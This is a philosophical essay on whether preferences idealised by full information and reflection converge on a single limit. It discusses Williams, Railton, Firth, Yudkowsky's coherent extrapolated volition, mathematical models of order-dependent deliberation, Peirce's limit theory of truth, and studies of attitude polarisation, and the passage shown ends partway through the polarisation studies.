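# Do idealised human preferences have a coherent limit? Biases, repeated argument and the end point of moral deliberation

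## Idealised preferences and the argument that they do not cohere

Many philosophers think that what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, depends in some way on what that person wants. But what people want now can depend on factual mistakes, or on never having imagined what getting it would be like. So these theories usually appeal to what someone would want after thinking under far better conditions, with all the relevant information and every argument heard.

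That appeal assumes that ideal reflection would lead a person to one particular set of preferences, which may not be true. An actual person's response to an argument may depend on what she already believes, which arguments she met first and the people around her. If idealisation does not remove those influences, one person might have several ideal selves who want different things. The problem belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. It also matters to anyone who proposes to act on what people would want after ideal reflection instead of what they ask for.

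### Petrol, gin and pineapple

The usual starting case comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams was drawn to both answers on whether the man has a reason to add tonic and drink it. If the man drinks, his reasons explain what he does just as they would if the bottle held gin. But it is odd to tell him that he has a reason to drink petrol, and much more natural to tell him that he only thinks he has one. Williams chose the second answer. On his account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The petrol case meets the first condition if the desire is to drink what is in this bottle, and the second if the desire is to drink gin.

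A person's actual desires can also leave out things that would be good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to taste it. His lack of desire hardly shows that pineapple wouldn't benefit him. He also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail.

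The petrol case is easy because the man's desire for gin stays the same, and information only corrects his view of how to satisfy it. The pineapple case is a little different, since tasting the pineapple would create a new desire. Williams went further. He counted it as deliberation to decide which of two conflicting aims carries more weight, or to imagine an outcome so concretely that one loses the desire for it. He allowed that other people's persuasion may prompt such changes. He also included loyalties, emotional habits and dispositions to evaluate among a person's motivations, all of which deliberation can alter. The more of this a theory includes in reflection, the less it holds fixed, and the less anyone can infer from the petrol case about where reflection will end.

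### Making something valuable, or only pointing to it

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after an idealisation procedure, a specified set of changes such as having more information or time, or making fewer errors.

Subjectivists hold that something is good for a person because of the right sort of desire. In Sobel's terms, the desire grounds the truth about what is good for that person and does not merely track it. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can also care what well-informed people would want, but as evidence of those facts, much as a good doctor's opinion is evidence of an illness and does not create it.

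David Enoch, the critic whom Sobel is answering, illustrates the gap with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the batteries, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order will match it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, fresh batteries would be no improvement, since any reading would be right. Enoch objects that subjectivists idealise the person who has the desires, as if to make those desires more accurate, while denying that there is any independent value for them to match.

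This difference determines what disagreement would mean. Suppose that two fully informed people want incompatible things for the world. If their wants are evidence about an independent value, then one of them is probably mistaken about it, and their disagreement doesn't count against the value itself. A subjectivist cannot give that explanation, but she can say that what is good for one person differs from what is good for the other, which may not be a problem for her view. If the two are fully informed versions of the same person, however, the subjectivist must either give a reason for preferring one version or accept indeterminacy, which means that there is no single correct answer because several end points are equally well qualified.

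### Observers and advisers

Theorists have specified the procedure in quite different ways. Roderick Firth's 1952 version replaces the person with an ideal observer, and an act is right, roughly, if any ideal observer would approve of it. According to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", able to picture them all vividly. The observer also has no personal stake or passions in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth limited the omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid circularity, since nobody could explain what moral facts are by appealing to an observer who must already know them.

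Firth's theory is more a relative of idealising subjectivism than an instance of it, because the ideal observer's reactions settle moral questions for everyone. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends this single standard because it lets people genuinely disagree. If "stealing is wrong" only reported the speaker's own attitudes, two people who seemed to contradict each other would each be describing their own attitudes. This advantage is lost if ideal observers react differently, and they might. Firth's last requirement is that the observer be normal in all other respects, and such a being has presumably had an upbringing, which could shape its reactions.

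Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from the actual person instead. In the central passage, quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines giving an individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances and of the laws of nature that bear on them. Railton calls the result A+. To find out what is good for A, one asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ now wants for himself.

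The theory asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because making someone ideal changes what he needs. A theory that overlooks this change commits what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. For example, A+ knows every street in the city and has no use for a map, but he can see that A, who is lost, should want one.

Railton made fairly modest claims for the moral theory he built around this account. He called moral properties "objective, though relational", and he thought nobody could know before inquiry how determinate moral judgements are, or even whether each is either true or false. He expected that no one kind of life would suit everybody. So he can accept a good deal of variety. But his account of a person's good requires some fact about what A+ would want for A, and A+ had to learn an enormous amount in some order or other.

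Sobel traces full-information accounts like Railton's back to John Stuart Mill's test, which asks people acquainted with two options which one they prefer, and he lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi and Rawls among those who developed or endorsed the idea. Philosophers still dispute it. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) criticises Railton's version and mentions other critics who think that an account of welfare needs no idealisation.

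### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at a similar idea from an engineering problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful artificial intelligence should try to do, if someone could build one that reliably pursued the task its makers gave it. He proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree.

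Yudkowsky's counterpart to the petrol example is a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his "volition" is for B. He then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks him a much harder question, how to design the artificial intelligence. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that different "Everett branches" of Fred, the parallel histories of one person on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, would probably write different AIs, so he already admits that one starting point can lead to several end points.

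The proposal extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes to become someone who hates nobody, the second wish counts against the first. People are also imagined to have "grown up farther together", because Yudkowsky did not want the opinions of somebody who had made every decision alone in a padded cell. The extrapolation applies only where it "converges rather than diverges", and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". It should include only the desires that people would want included, and they should have a say in how the machine interprets the result.

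Yudkowsky would not have needed the clauses about convergence and coherence if he had expected everyone to end up wanting the same things. He had three terms, which he called ad hoc, for what can go wrong.

*Spread* is high when a person's extrapolated volition is random, unpredictable or too hard to compute. For example, the best possible prediction might be that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

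*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, Fred is muddled about a banana if he would not want it once he had it, but would complain indignantly if he did not get it.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree with it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

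Spread comes closest to the present problem, but a volition may have spread either because nobody can work out the answer or because there isn't one, and these cases are worth distinguishing. Yudkowsky had both in mind. His causes of spread include fixed but unknown facts as well as quantum randomness, and he granted that a definite answer may not exist even in principle. Path dependence, where the final view depends on the route taken, fits neither case very well. Each order of hearing the same arguments might lead to its own perfectly predictable conclusion, and the problem would be that nobody had specified which order counts.

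Coherence is a matter of degree. People's extrapolated volitions cohere when many of them agree strongly, with little muddle or spread where they agree and no strong opposition. The number of people who share a preference is not decisive, since a muddled, minor preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Yudkowsky accepted that the procedure might find nothing that humanity coherently wants, in which case the machine should stop rather than guess. He also accepted that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own criterion. This did not worry him, provided that humanity ended up somewhere nice to live.

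He gave reasons to expect a fair amount of agreement. Disputes that rest on different guesses about facts should shrink as people know more, and those that come from poor solutions to problems should shrink as people think better. He also argued that hatreds between peoples cancel each other out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. His hope is reasonable, but whether people would in fact agree is an empirical question.

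Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more knowledge and control of oneself. It also combines the engineering proposal with a metaethical theory, on which to ask what is right is to ask what an idealised version of the speaker would want. In 2004 Yudkowsky had denied that the output of such a machine would have any moral authority, so a failure of convergence is more serious for the later version. Engineers could still respond by abandoning the machine, but the word "right" would no longer have the referent that the theory gives it.

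Arbital advises that incoherence about pizza toppings is harmless, but that a procedure that finds no coherent human wish to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making machine has probably construed "volition" in a silly way. That seems fair in the paperclip case, but it would be risky as a general policy. If every failure to cohere counted against the construal, no discovery about human beings could count against the idea that idealised preferences cohere. Arbital does allow that every reasonable construal might fail, and that people would then need another notion of what it means to help.

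### The argument in five premises

The following argument against a single answer is a reconstruction that combines several objections philosophers often raise separately.

1. People's responses to moral arguments depend on their prior views, on the order in which they hear the arguments, and on the company they keep while deliberating.
2. Further argument can enlarge the differences that result.
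3. An idealisation procedure either keeps these dispositions or removes them.
4. If it keeps them, reflection has no unique end point.
5. If it removes them, it needs a standard of correct response to argument, which is the very thing that idealisation was meant to supply.

If all five hold, either "what people would want after ideal reflection" has no single answer, or its answer comes from somewhere else.

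Premise 1 is a claim about actual people, and experimenters can test it. They can give different groups the same cases in different orders and look for an order effect, a difference in judgement caused only by the order. They can ask people to rate evidence on both sides of a question and look for biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence stronger when it supports what one already believes. They can also bring like-minded people together and look for group polarisation, in which the group moves towards a more extreme form of its initial view. Although A+ is very different from a volunteer in an experiment, A+ begins as A, and a procedure that starts from a real person has to start from that person's dispositions.

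Premise 2 matters more to the argument than its mild wording suggests. If early differences fade as people hear more, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped, then premise 1 describes a sort of noise that a reasoner with unlimited time could ignore. Experiments on attitude polarisation bear on this directly, since they check whether people with opposed views move further apart after receiving the same mixed evidence. Mathematical models of belief revision are also relevant, because they can run for longer than any experiment and can leave out bias altogether. But differences that "can" grow might do so for a while and then vanish, and the objection requires some of them to last. How long they must last depends on what one means by a limit of deliberation, the state that someone's views approach as reflection continues without end.

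Premise 3 is close to a truism. A procedure might keep some dispositions and remove others, but it must still either keep or remove each one. We have to find out which ones it keeps by reading the procedure, not by experiment. Firth removes passion and personal interest. Railton removes ignorance and defects of instrumental reasoning, which doesn't obviously affect A's loyalties or temperament. Yudkowsky lets people's wishes about themselves determine what is removed.

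Premise 4 is a bigger problem for some theories than for others. Divergence between people is very damaging to Firth's theory, which requires ideal observers to agree. The 2004 proposal loses whatever part of its output people diverge about, while Railton's theory is mostly unaffected. Divergence between the routes open to a single person threatens all three. The evidence for this second kind of divergence comes partly from the experiments on order and partly from philosophical arguments about what someone would have to go through to become fully informed.

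A defender might reply to premise 4 by stipulating a route, but she would then need to explain why that route has authority. Or she might reply that the end points could differ and still have a lot in common. For example, presumably nobody's ideal self wants to drink the petrol. This second reply seems right, though it gives up uniqueness. It may still keep a good part of what people wanted uniqueness for.

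The remaining premise, premise 5, is a question for metaethics rather than experiment. Everyone wants idealisation to remove some dispositions. If a man's moral conclusions depend on which of two arguments he happened to hear first, it is natural to say that he has made a mistake his ideal self would not make. When a question has an independent answer, as the question of what time it is does, a habit is a fault if it leads people away from that answer. A subjectivist thinks moral questions have no such answer, and so needs a different kind of reason for removing a man's stubbornness but keeping his loyalty.

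Sobel thinks there is one. He argues that information belongs in the procedure because it gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like, and one can want that without any view about which option should win. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers make sure the person is equally hungry for each flavour, cleanse the palate between samples and vary the order, and they need not know the right answer beforehand. This is a good reply to the charge that subjectivists rig the procedure to get results they have already chosen. But it works for ice cream because the person's taste exists before the test and the test leaves it mostly unchanged. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to doubt that moral views likewise exist before deliberation and are mostly unchanged by it.

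Yudkowsky's solution is to apply the person's own standards in stages. He grants that it makes no sense to ask what definition of "wise" a person would choose if she were wiser, since the question presupposes its answer. But one can ask what definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the same of the resulting self, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity, but different starting points may still lead to different final answers, as he acknowledged for his own proposal. A stable answer is also only weak evidence of a correct one, because people who have adopted a view usually approve of whatever persuaded them.

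## What it means for deliberation to have a limit

Yudkowsky's staged procedure might never settle on an answer, or it might settle on one when it could as easily have settled on another. To distinguish these possibilities, it helps to use a simple model that treats deliberation as a state of opinion that changes each time the person considers an argument.

Let x be someone's confidence in a moral claim, such as that eating meat is wrong, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Each time she considers an argument, a rule determines her new x from her old x and that argument. A real person's state includes much more, such as her memories, temperament and other views, but one number is enough to show what can go wrong.

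Someone who speaks of "the" limit of her deliberation might be assuming any of four things.

1. *Settling.* Her opinion approaches some value and stays near it. More exactly, for any margin, however small, there comes a time after which her opinion never again leaves that margin around the value.
2. *Independence of order.* She approaches the same value in whatever order she hears the same arguments.
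3. *Independence of starting point.* She approaches the same value whatever opinion she starts with, and so does everyone else.
4. *Independence of procedure.* The value stays the same if we replace the rule with another that is equally reasonable.

A subjectivist doesn't need all of these, and Railton can accept that different people reach different conclusions. But the same person could have started from a different opinion if she had read a different newspaper that morning, and Railton does need her ideal self to be the same despite small accidents like that.

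### Some rules and where they lead

Suppose each argument moves her halfway from her present opinion to 0.6. If she starts at 0, she goes to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on. If she starts at 1, she goes to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on. After ten arguments she is within 0.001 of 0.6 from either start. Moving a third of the way each time would take longer but also lead to 0.6. This is more or less what people hope ideal reflection is like, but the rule leads to 0.6 only because somebody wrote 0.6 into it. That is fine if 0.6 represents an independent fact that arguments help people find. For a subjectivist, no such number exists before deliberation begins, and a rule with 0.7 in it would converge just as well.

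Now suppose her new opinion is x + 0.5x(1−x)(2x−1). The last factor is positive when x is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so every argument pushes her further in the direction she already leans. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 reach about 0.41 and 0.59 after ten arguments, and 0.04 and 0.96 after twenty. Each person's opinion settles, but the first approaches 0 and the second approaches 1 because of a difference of only 0.02 at the start.

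Under a third rule, the new opinion is 1−x. Someone who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on forever, like a person who is always persuaded by the latest objection. Only someone who starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, so a rule can have a single resting point that almost nobody reaches.

People do sometimes go round in circles like this. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) recounts experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic with pairs of gambles. One gamble offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a larger one. In a casino, 81% of the participants who preferred to play the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one. Some of them kept paying the experimenters to swap one gamble for the other, without playing either.

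These rules treat all arguments alike, so they cannot show an effect of order. Order does matter if an argument in favour moves her halfway to 1 and an argument against moves her halfway to 0. Starting from 0.5, she ends at 0.375 if she hears the favourable argument first (0.75, then 0.375) and at 0.625 if she hears it second (0.25, then 0.625). If the favourable argument instead tripled her odds and the opposing one cut them to a third, she would return to 0.5 in either order. Whether order matters depends on how she combines arguments, and both ways seem reasonable.

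With endlessly many arguments, order can matter even when swapping any two neighbouring arguments changes nothing. For example, a person's confidence might be measured on a scale with no top or bottom, with the arguments in favour raising it by 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and the arguments against lowering it by 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. If she hears them alternately, the total approaches about 0.69. If she hears two in favour for every one against, it approaches about 1.04, and other orders can produce any total. She eventually hears every argument in each case, so "every argument heard" may not describe a single state of mind.

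### An urn that always settles

Chance can also decide where a process settles. Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this repeats forever. Pemantle (2007) states in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that, with probability 1, the share of red balls settles at a limit that is random and uniform between 0 and 1. A limit between 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore as likely as one between 0.5 and 0.6. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plots five simulated runs of 1,000 draws, in which the share levels off at a different value each time.

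Early draws have the most influence. If the first ball is red, the odds that red will end up in the majority rise from even to three to one, but a red ball drawn after a thousand others makes almost no difference. We might compare this to a person who becomes more likely to think of considerations in favour of a view each time she dwells on one. Her opinion would settle, but she couldn't tell from how settled it felt that it could have settled somewhere else.

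Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that this effect depends on which draws occurred, not on their order. After three red draws and one black, the urn holds the same balls whatever the order, so the chances for the next draw are the same. (Page reserves "path dependence" for processes where the order matters as well, which is narrower than the usual meaning.) A defender of ideal reflection can therefore reply that an ideal reasoner hears every argument, so chance can't leave any out. I think this reply works only if the stock of arguments is fixed beforehand. If people invent arguments as they go, and invent more of them for the side they already favour, two runs of the same person's reflection need never contain the same arguments.

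The urn's long-run behaviour also depends heavily on the rule. In a variant due to Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the other colour too. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share of red always ends at one half, which Pemantle remarks that many people find counterintuitive. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes variants that change the chance of drawing a colour. If that chance is proportional to the square root of the number of balls of the colour, the two colours end up with equal shares. If it is proportional to the square of the number, eventually only one colour is drawn. The original urn, where the chance is proportional to the number itself, lies between them. I doubt that we could say which of these rules best represents ideal reflection, and they differ on whether there is one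 possible end point, two or a continuum.

### Contraction

Some mathematical conditions rule out such failures. A rule is a *contraction* if it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, for example if it always leaves at most 90% of the distance between them. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating a contraction leads from every starting point to the same resting point, provided the space of possible states has no gap where that point should be. Averaging towards 0.6 is a contraction because it halves every distance. The polarising rule widens the distance between 0.49 and 0.51 by about a quarter, and the rule 1−x leaves all distances unchanged.

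For human reflection to be a contraction, considering the same argument would have to close at least a fixed fraction of the gap between any two people, however far apart or close they started. This condition is demanding, and it also requires a way to measure the distance between two moral outlooks, which is easy when an outlook is a number and much harder otherwise.

Even then, Banach's theorem covers one rule applied over and over, and a person who deliberates hears different arguments. Moving halfway to 1 is a contraction, and so is moving halfway to 0. But someone who hears the two arguments alternately for ever ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Two people who start far apart and hear them in the same order will come to agree with each other at every moment, while both keep changing their minds. (Theorems about Bayesian reasoners, who revise probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence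 comes in, also have early differences fading away, under conditions of their own.)

### Confluence

The other guarantee applies to a person who revises her views one step at a time until there is nothing left to revise. Max Newman proved in 1942 that she will reach the same end by every route if two conditions hold. The first is *termination*, which means that no chain of revisions goes on for ever. The second is *local confluence*, which means that whenever she could take either of two steps, further steps can bring the two results back together. In arithmetic, for example, (3+4)×(2+5) comes to 49 whichever bracket one works out first. The guarantee covers only routes from the same starting point, and a different starting point may lead to a different end.

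Local confluence alone does not guarantee a single end point. Someone wavering about meat, for example, may lean against eating it or in favour. When she leans against, she may either give it up for good or swing to leaning in favour. When she leans in favour, she may either decide for good to eat it or swing back. Local confluence holds because, whenever she could make a final decision, she could instead swing the other way, swing back and then make that same decision. Yet she may finish with either of two opposite decisions. Newman's result doesn't apply because she could also waver for ever.

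In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, Christian List (2002) shows what it would take for a reasoner to be free of order effects. He imagines an agent who considers propositions one by one. She has an initial disposition on each, the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She follows that disposition unless the propositions she has already accepted logically settle the matter, in which case she accepts what they imply.

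Suppose she is disposed to accept each of the following:

- It is wrong to cause serious suffering for the pleasure of a meal.
- If that is wrong, then eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong.
- Eating factory-farmed chicken is not wrong.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three are not. If she considers them in the order given, she has to conclude that eating the chicken is wrong, but in reverse order she has to give up the principle about suffering. Either way, she reasons validly and ends with consistent views.

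List proves that an agent can reach contradictory conclusions in this way if and only if her initial dispositions violate a condition he calls strong consistency, as these do. A milder dependence on order arises when her dispositions are strongly consistent but she isn't disposed to accept everything that follows from what she accepts. She then answers a question under one order that she leaves open under another. List thinks the all-or-nothing treatment of belief is more plausible for normative propositions than for factual ones, which makes the model a good fit for moral deliberation.

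An ideal reasoner would be safe, because her dispositions would be consistent and she would accept all their consequences, but in List's model deliberation would also leave her opinions exactly as they were. The people who need to deliberate are those whose dispositions conflict. We could make their dispositions consistent before they start, but we would have to choose how, since there are three ways to repair the set about the chicken by dropping one member.

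Alternatively, she could keep her newest judgement and revise the older ones to fit, a possible rule that List also mentions. No early commitment would then bind her permanently. But she might drop the principle for the sake of the chicken, find the principle convincing again the next day, and never finish. List's own process has to end, because she considers each of finitely many propositions only once. Protecting earlier decisions seems to help deliberation end, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the order in which she considers things.

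Gold and List think framing effects show that people's dispositions are inconsistent in this way. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 78% of them chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that the wording changes which background considerations people take up first, and that their conflicting dispositions then lead them to different choices. Kahneman and Tversky instead explained the results by a tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. Neither group has a false belief about the outcomes on either explanation, so we could not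 decide which reaction to keep by correcting false beliefs.

A group's conclusions can depend on the order in which it considers questions, even if every member is perfectly consistent. List gives the example of a court of three judges who agree that a conclusion holds if and only if two premises do. One judge accepts both premises, and each of the others accepts a different one. If the court votes on the premises first, each gets a majority and the conclusion follows. If it votes on the conclusion first, the conclusion loses by two to one, and the court then has to reject a premise that a majority accepts. List proves that dependence on order is unavoidable for a group that honours its earlier decisions, allows any consistent combination of individual views, treats members equally and decides every question. Yudkowsky's proposal might avoid this by leaving some questions undecided, since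 his machine is supposed to do nothing where people's wishes don't cohere.

### Peirce and the end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Peirce used the idea of a limit of thought to explain truth. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) reports that Peirce took truth to mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He compared inquiry to the calculation of π, where 3.14159 is slightly wrong and each further decimal place reduces the error.

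Peirce didn't imagine a day when inquiry would be complete. Legg explains that he could hold that every question gets answered at some time without holding that they are all answered at any one time, just as everyone has a father though nobody is the father of everyone. A defender of ideal reflection can likewise say that there may be a fact about what someone would finally want on each question, even if no stage of her reflection contains all the answers.

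The circle fixes π before anyone calculates it, which is why different methods of calculation agree. Peirce thought that inquiry is similarly guided by real things whose characters don't depend on our opinions. Someone might persuade himself and every witness that the inkstand on his table is an optical illusion, but Peirce expected cameras, scales and new witnesses to prove them wrong eventually. If moral value depends on what people would want after deliberation, as the subjectivist holds, then nothing outside their deliberation can correct it in this way.

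Critics doubt that inquiry would settle every question even about physical things. J. J. C. Smart's example was whether Winston Churchill sneezed exactly twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. Presumably there is a fact about this that no one will ever discover. Peirce warned against assuming that a question can never be answered. Auguste Comte had said that the chemical composition of the stars was unknowable, and the spectroscope appeared soon afterwards. Legg sides with Peirce. The critics can't be sure that such questions will stay unanswered, but this shows only that inquiry might settle them, not that it would.

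Bertrand Russell complained that Peirce was committed to "some very rash assertion" on any reading. By 1908 Peirce no longer claimed that there must be a belief that someone would reach by inquiring far enough. He wrote of such a belief, "I only say that that alone is what I call Truth." He now treated convergence as a hope that makes sense of inquiring at all. Dabay defends another retreat, from a finite account of inquiry to an infinite one, to avoid Fitch's paradox, an argument that if all truths are knowable then all are already known.

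A scientist may need only to hope that a limit exists, but an idealising subjectivist needs it to exist. If what is good for someone is what she would want in the limit, and her wants do not converge, the theory does not determine what is good for her.

W. V. O. Quine made two further objections. He argued that "nearer than" makes sense for numbers but not for theories, so inquiry can't literally approach anything. He also argued that observation might never single out one theory as better than all possible rivals, however long inquiry continues. Legg answers the first objection by saying that a theory comes nearer to the truth when it gains new predictive power, as Copernicus's did despite its false predictions. That is a good answer for astronomy, but it is hard to see what a moral outlook would have to predict for the same test to apply. To the second objection, she replies that people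 who expect a single answer are more likely to make progress. This gives us a reason to look for a single answer, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Peirce also saw that an opinion can settle very easily. He describes a man who resolves never to change his opinions and ignores all the evidence against them. If the man's will is strong enough, his doubts are over and he has reached the end of reasoning. In the simple model his rule is that x stays x, so he settles immediately and the order of the arguments makes no difference. He fully meets two of the four requirements, but we still wouldn't call the result his ideal opinion. Requiring agreement doesn't help much either. In a passage quoted in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Peirce grants that human perversity might make an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the human race lasts. He could still call it false,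 because investigation carried far enough would reach something else.

It is less clear what that something else would be for values. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post about giving an AI good values, observes that people who reflect on their morality stop when it is self-consistent and they feel no urge to change it. They hope their initial values have guided them to a good result, but the definition of the stopping point doesn't mention those values.

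### What a finite experiment can show

An experiment can't prove that someone's views settle, because settling depends on everything that happens after some point and an experiment covers only finitely many arguments. Under the polarising rule, the people who began at 0.49 and 0.51 are still only 0.04 apart after three arguments, so an experimenter who stopped there might well find no difference between them. Shrinking changes don't prove settling either. If successive arguments raise someone's confidence by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, on a scale with no top, each change is smaller than the last, but the total still grows without bound.

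Researchers can just as easily mistake a temporary effect of history for a permanent one. Page describes an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds for the next, so a short experiment would detect an effect of past draws, but the share of each colour always approaches one half. Similarly, an experiment may show that the order of two arguments changes people's immediate judgements without showing that it would change the judgements they eventually reach.

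Experiments can refute some claims about limits more easily than they can establish any. If two people reliably move apart when they consider the same argument, human responses, as they are now, are not a contraction. There could still be a unique limit, because a rule can lead everyone to the same place without being a contraction. Experimenters can also estimate the rule by which people revise their opinions, and mathematicians can work out where it would lead if people followed it for ever. But that answer depends on the assumption that people would respond to the ten-thousandth argument as they did to the third.

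Pólya's urn would be hard to recognise from a single run, however long. A long run gives a good estimate of the share at which that run will settle, but it doesn't show that another run would settle elsewhere. Finding that out requires starting again with two balls, and nobody can restart a person's moral education.

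## Attitude polarisation: do more arguments drive people apart?

The second premise of the argument against a single answer was that further argument can widen people's initial differences. The usual evidence is an experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one favouring each side, and both groups said afterwards that they had become more convinced of their original views. If people generally respond to evidence this way, hearing every argument would only move each person further in the direction she already leaned. Replications have produced similar self-reports, but these are poor evidence that anyone's view of capital punishment changed.

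### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 24 who strongly supported capital punishment and 24 who strongly opposed it. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, each student then read about two studies, invented by Lord and colleagues, of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The two studies reached opposite conclusions, and Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which conclusion and which study came first.

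A student first saw a card with a study's result and rated how far it had changed her views, from −8 to 8. She then read how the researchers had done the study and what critics said about it. She rated how well they had done it and how convincing it was, explained her ratings in a short essay, and rated the change in her views again. Then she repeated these steps with the other study.

The ratings of the studies showed biased assimilation. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study favouring deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other for how well it was conducted and 3.2 points higher for how convincing it was. Opponents favoured the study against deterrence by 1.8 and 2.2 points. Participants' ratings of how their own attitudes had changed seemed to show attitude polarisation too. After both studies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and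 opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

Biased assimilation and polarisation are easy to confuse. Biased assimilation, as Lord and colleagues measured it, concerns how people judge the evidence, while polarisation concerns their views on capital punishment. As Guess and Coppock point out, someone can rate a study as poor and still shift their view because of it. Whether people's views move apart depends on how much weight they give each study, which the quality ratings don't measure.

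Suppose that a supporter moves up one point for each favourable study and down half a point for each unfavourable one, while an opponent moves up half a point and down one point. After one study of each kind, the supporter is half a point higher and the opponent half a point lower. They have moved apart, even though each study moved both of them in the direction it supported. Researchers use the word *backlash* for a stronger reaction, in which unwelcome evidence moves people away from the conclusion it supports. Enough unwelcome evidence will eventually change the mind of someone who only discounts it, but not of someone who always reacts with backlash.

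The 1979 figures appear to show backlash, but only after the students had read the details of a study. When they had seen just the result, both groups reported shifting their views in its direction. Supporters moved up 1.3 points after the favourable result and down 0.7 after the unfavourable one, and opponents moved up 0.4 and down 0.9. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more favourable and opponents less favourable, whichever study they had read. This seems to be a problem for ideal reflection, which is supposed to consist largely of looking closely at the evidence.

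Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views on capital punishment had changed, rather than comparing their views at the start and end. This measure is weak because a supporter who has just found fault with the opposing study might answer "more in favour" simply to say which side she is on. The experiment also had no comparison group. Every student read both studies, so there was no way to tell what they would have said after reading something else.

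### Asking the same question twice

An obvious remedy is to ask people for their view before and after they read the evidence, and compare the answers. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) examined polarisation in four studies, using essays on two controversial issues. They again found plenty of biased assimilation, which was associated with reported attitude change. People also reported polarising on capital punishment, generally more so when their attitudes were extreme. But according to Guess and Coppock, who list this work among five sets of replications, no replication that compared answers before and after has found polarisation.

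Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence does happen, but infrequently. They separated two changes that researchers had counted together. They regarded a shift from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarisation, but preferred to call a shift from a neutral position to a moderate one "articulating a position". For example, a person who has never thought about a new tax may read both sides and come out mildly in favour without becoming entrenched.

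They also suggest that simply thinking about the issue, rather than the new evidence, changes people's views in such experiments. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) describe work by Abraham Tesser in which people who thought about something for longer came to hold more extreme attitudes to it, perhaps because thinking makes the parts of an attitude more consistent with each other. In their own three studies, reported in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, they found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they repeatedly said whether they were for or against something. They found a similar effect when people spoke freely instead of choosing from fixed answers.

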